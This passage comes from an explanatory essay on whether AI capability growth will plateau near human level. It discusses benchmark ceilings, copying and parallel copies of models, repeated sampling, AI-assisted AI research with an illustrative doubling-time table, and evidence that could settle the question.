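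In Go, a version of AlphaGo that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May. Progress in draughts did reach a limit, but it was set by the game rather than by human ability. In 2007, researchers worked out how either side can always force a draw.

ImageNet progress slowed after 2015, possibly because of how the benchmark is scored. People supplied the labels, so a model loses marks when it is right and the labellers were wrong. Tests for diabetic eye disease have the same problem, since the correct answer is whatever a panel of specialists agrees on. A program that noticed early damage that all the specialists had missed would get a worse score. With scoring like this, measured progress has to level off near human level even if the ability keeps improving.

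A model can also outscore people on a test without being better at the skill the test is meant to measure. AIhub describes research based on the observation that people still recognised objects better than models in real-world use, even though the models did well on the standard datasets.

### Ways of improving that a child lacks

Magnus Carlsen can teach chess through books and coaching, but each pupil has to spend years learning, and none will acquire all of his skill. Once a developer has trained or improved a model, they can copy its weights to another machine in minutes, and the copy doesn't have to repeat the training. Most of an expert's skill is also lost when the expert dies, whereas developers can keep a model's old weights and build on them.

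Companies can also run many copies of a model at once, as Anthropic did when more than 1,000 copies of Claude Fable 5.2 worked on one operating system. This helps most when a job divides into parts, but it doesn't necessarily produce better thinking. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. If a model doesn't understand a problem, its copies may all make similar mistakes.

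Developers can also get better answers from a model by using more computing power. OpenAI's o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt at each problem, 83% when OpenAI took its most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. A student can also think for longer or check their work, but can't make 1,000 attempts at the same time.

The gain from repeated attempts depends on being able to recognise a good answer. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A program that can check the answers will find a correct one whenever there is one. Without some way to check, the user doesn't know which of the fifty answers to trust.

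These advantages mean that an AI as able as one adult could do more than one adult can, though they don't guarantee that AI will far surpass people. Even if the underlying model stopped improving at that point, its owner could make it faster, run more copies of it and let it work for longer.

### AI that helps to build its successor

Unlike children, AI models already help build their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

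People still supervise the work that models "lead". Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the index would be too high if those models overrate what models contribute. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss for that reason, but outsiders should treat 26% as a rough figure.

The index doesn't measure how much faster the company is moving. Suppose the 26% used to take 26% of everyone's time and now takes none. The other 74% takes as long as before, so the whole job goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A larger speed-up requires AI to help with the rest of the work too, which it does.

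METR estimates that scores at Anthropic are rising almost twice as fast as before, which is well above 1.35 times. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of progress. The two findings are compatible because METR's interval extends well below two. Even a real doubling wouldn't show whether progress feeds on itself, because AI assistance could double the speed of research once without increasing it further.

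The process can keep accelerating only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs. Discoveries usually get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose the first doubling of a model's ability takes a year, and each later doubling needs twice as much research as the one before. The table shows how long the doublings would take, depending on how much each one multiplies the company's monthly research capacity. The numbers are invented.

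| Research capacity after each doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |

In the first row, progress slows down even though AI helps with AI research throughout. In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they would never add up to more than three years, however many doublings there were. That can't happen in reality, because something else, such as the supply of chips, would limit progress first.

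Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. AI can add research labour quickly, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and extra copies of a model use the same chips. A company with ten times as many researchers and no more chips would have far more untested ideas. Choosing which ones to test would then be more valuable, and so far people mostly make that choice, even for OpenAI's "research intern".

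### The case for slowing near the human level

The best reason to expect AI to slow down near the human level is that AI has learned mostly from people. A model does better in pre-training if it predicts what a writer wrote, including the writer's mistakes. Progress might therefore be fast while models catch up with what people have written down, and slower once they have to discover things themselves.

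A model that learns by imitating people can still know more than any one person, because it can combine what physicists, doctors and programmers know. Developers can also let a model practise against a score. One version of AlphaGo learned only by playing itself, without human games, and won 89 games out of 100 against an earlier version. This kind of practice depends on a reliable score, which Go provides because it has an exact rule for who has won. Mathematics and software often have something nearly as good.

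Developers can't automatically check the wording of a difficult letter or the choice of a research topic, as they can many answers in mathematics and programming. They usually ask people which of two answers is better, and people can reward an answer that sounds convincing over one that is right. As models approach the level of the best judges, those judges get worse at telling which answers are improvements. Progress in abilities that depend on human judgement could therefore slow near the human level, while progress in mathematics and programming continues well past it.

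A model can get around this problem when events eventually show who was right, as they do with forecasts and drug trials. But the results may take years, as with the farmer's harvests, and neither better thinking nor more copies of the model can make a five-year trial finish in a month.

This case for a slowdown doesn't depend on AI having an adulthood. If developers found a good way to score judgement, or a way for models to learn much more from each experiment, there would be less reason, or none, to expect a slowdown in those areas.

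### What would tell the two views apart

The most useful evidence would come from tasks where models have already passed the best people and scores can still rise. Chess is one. Program speed is another, since a tester can measure how fast software runs even if no human can match it. If AI slows near the human level for some general reason, improvement on many such tasks should slow soon after models pass the experts. If the limits come instead from data and scoring, improvement should continue on these tasks and slow mainly on tasks that people judge.

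For tasks that people grade, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on people recognising better work. They could have models and experts choose which of a set of experiments to run, then run them all and compare how well each group's choices turned out. If models caught up with the experts and stayed level through several releases, while the models' scores in mathematics and programming kept rising, that would be good evidence that their judgement had plateaued.

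Evidence on self-improvement would have to cover more than one increase in speed. If the speed-up at Anthropic rose from twofold to threefold to fivefold, while spending on computing grew no faster than before, it would look like the last row of the table. If it stayed near twofold, that would suggest that AI had become a very good research assistant but that something else determined the rate of progress.
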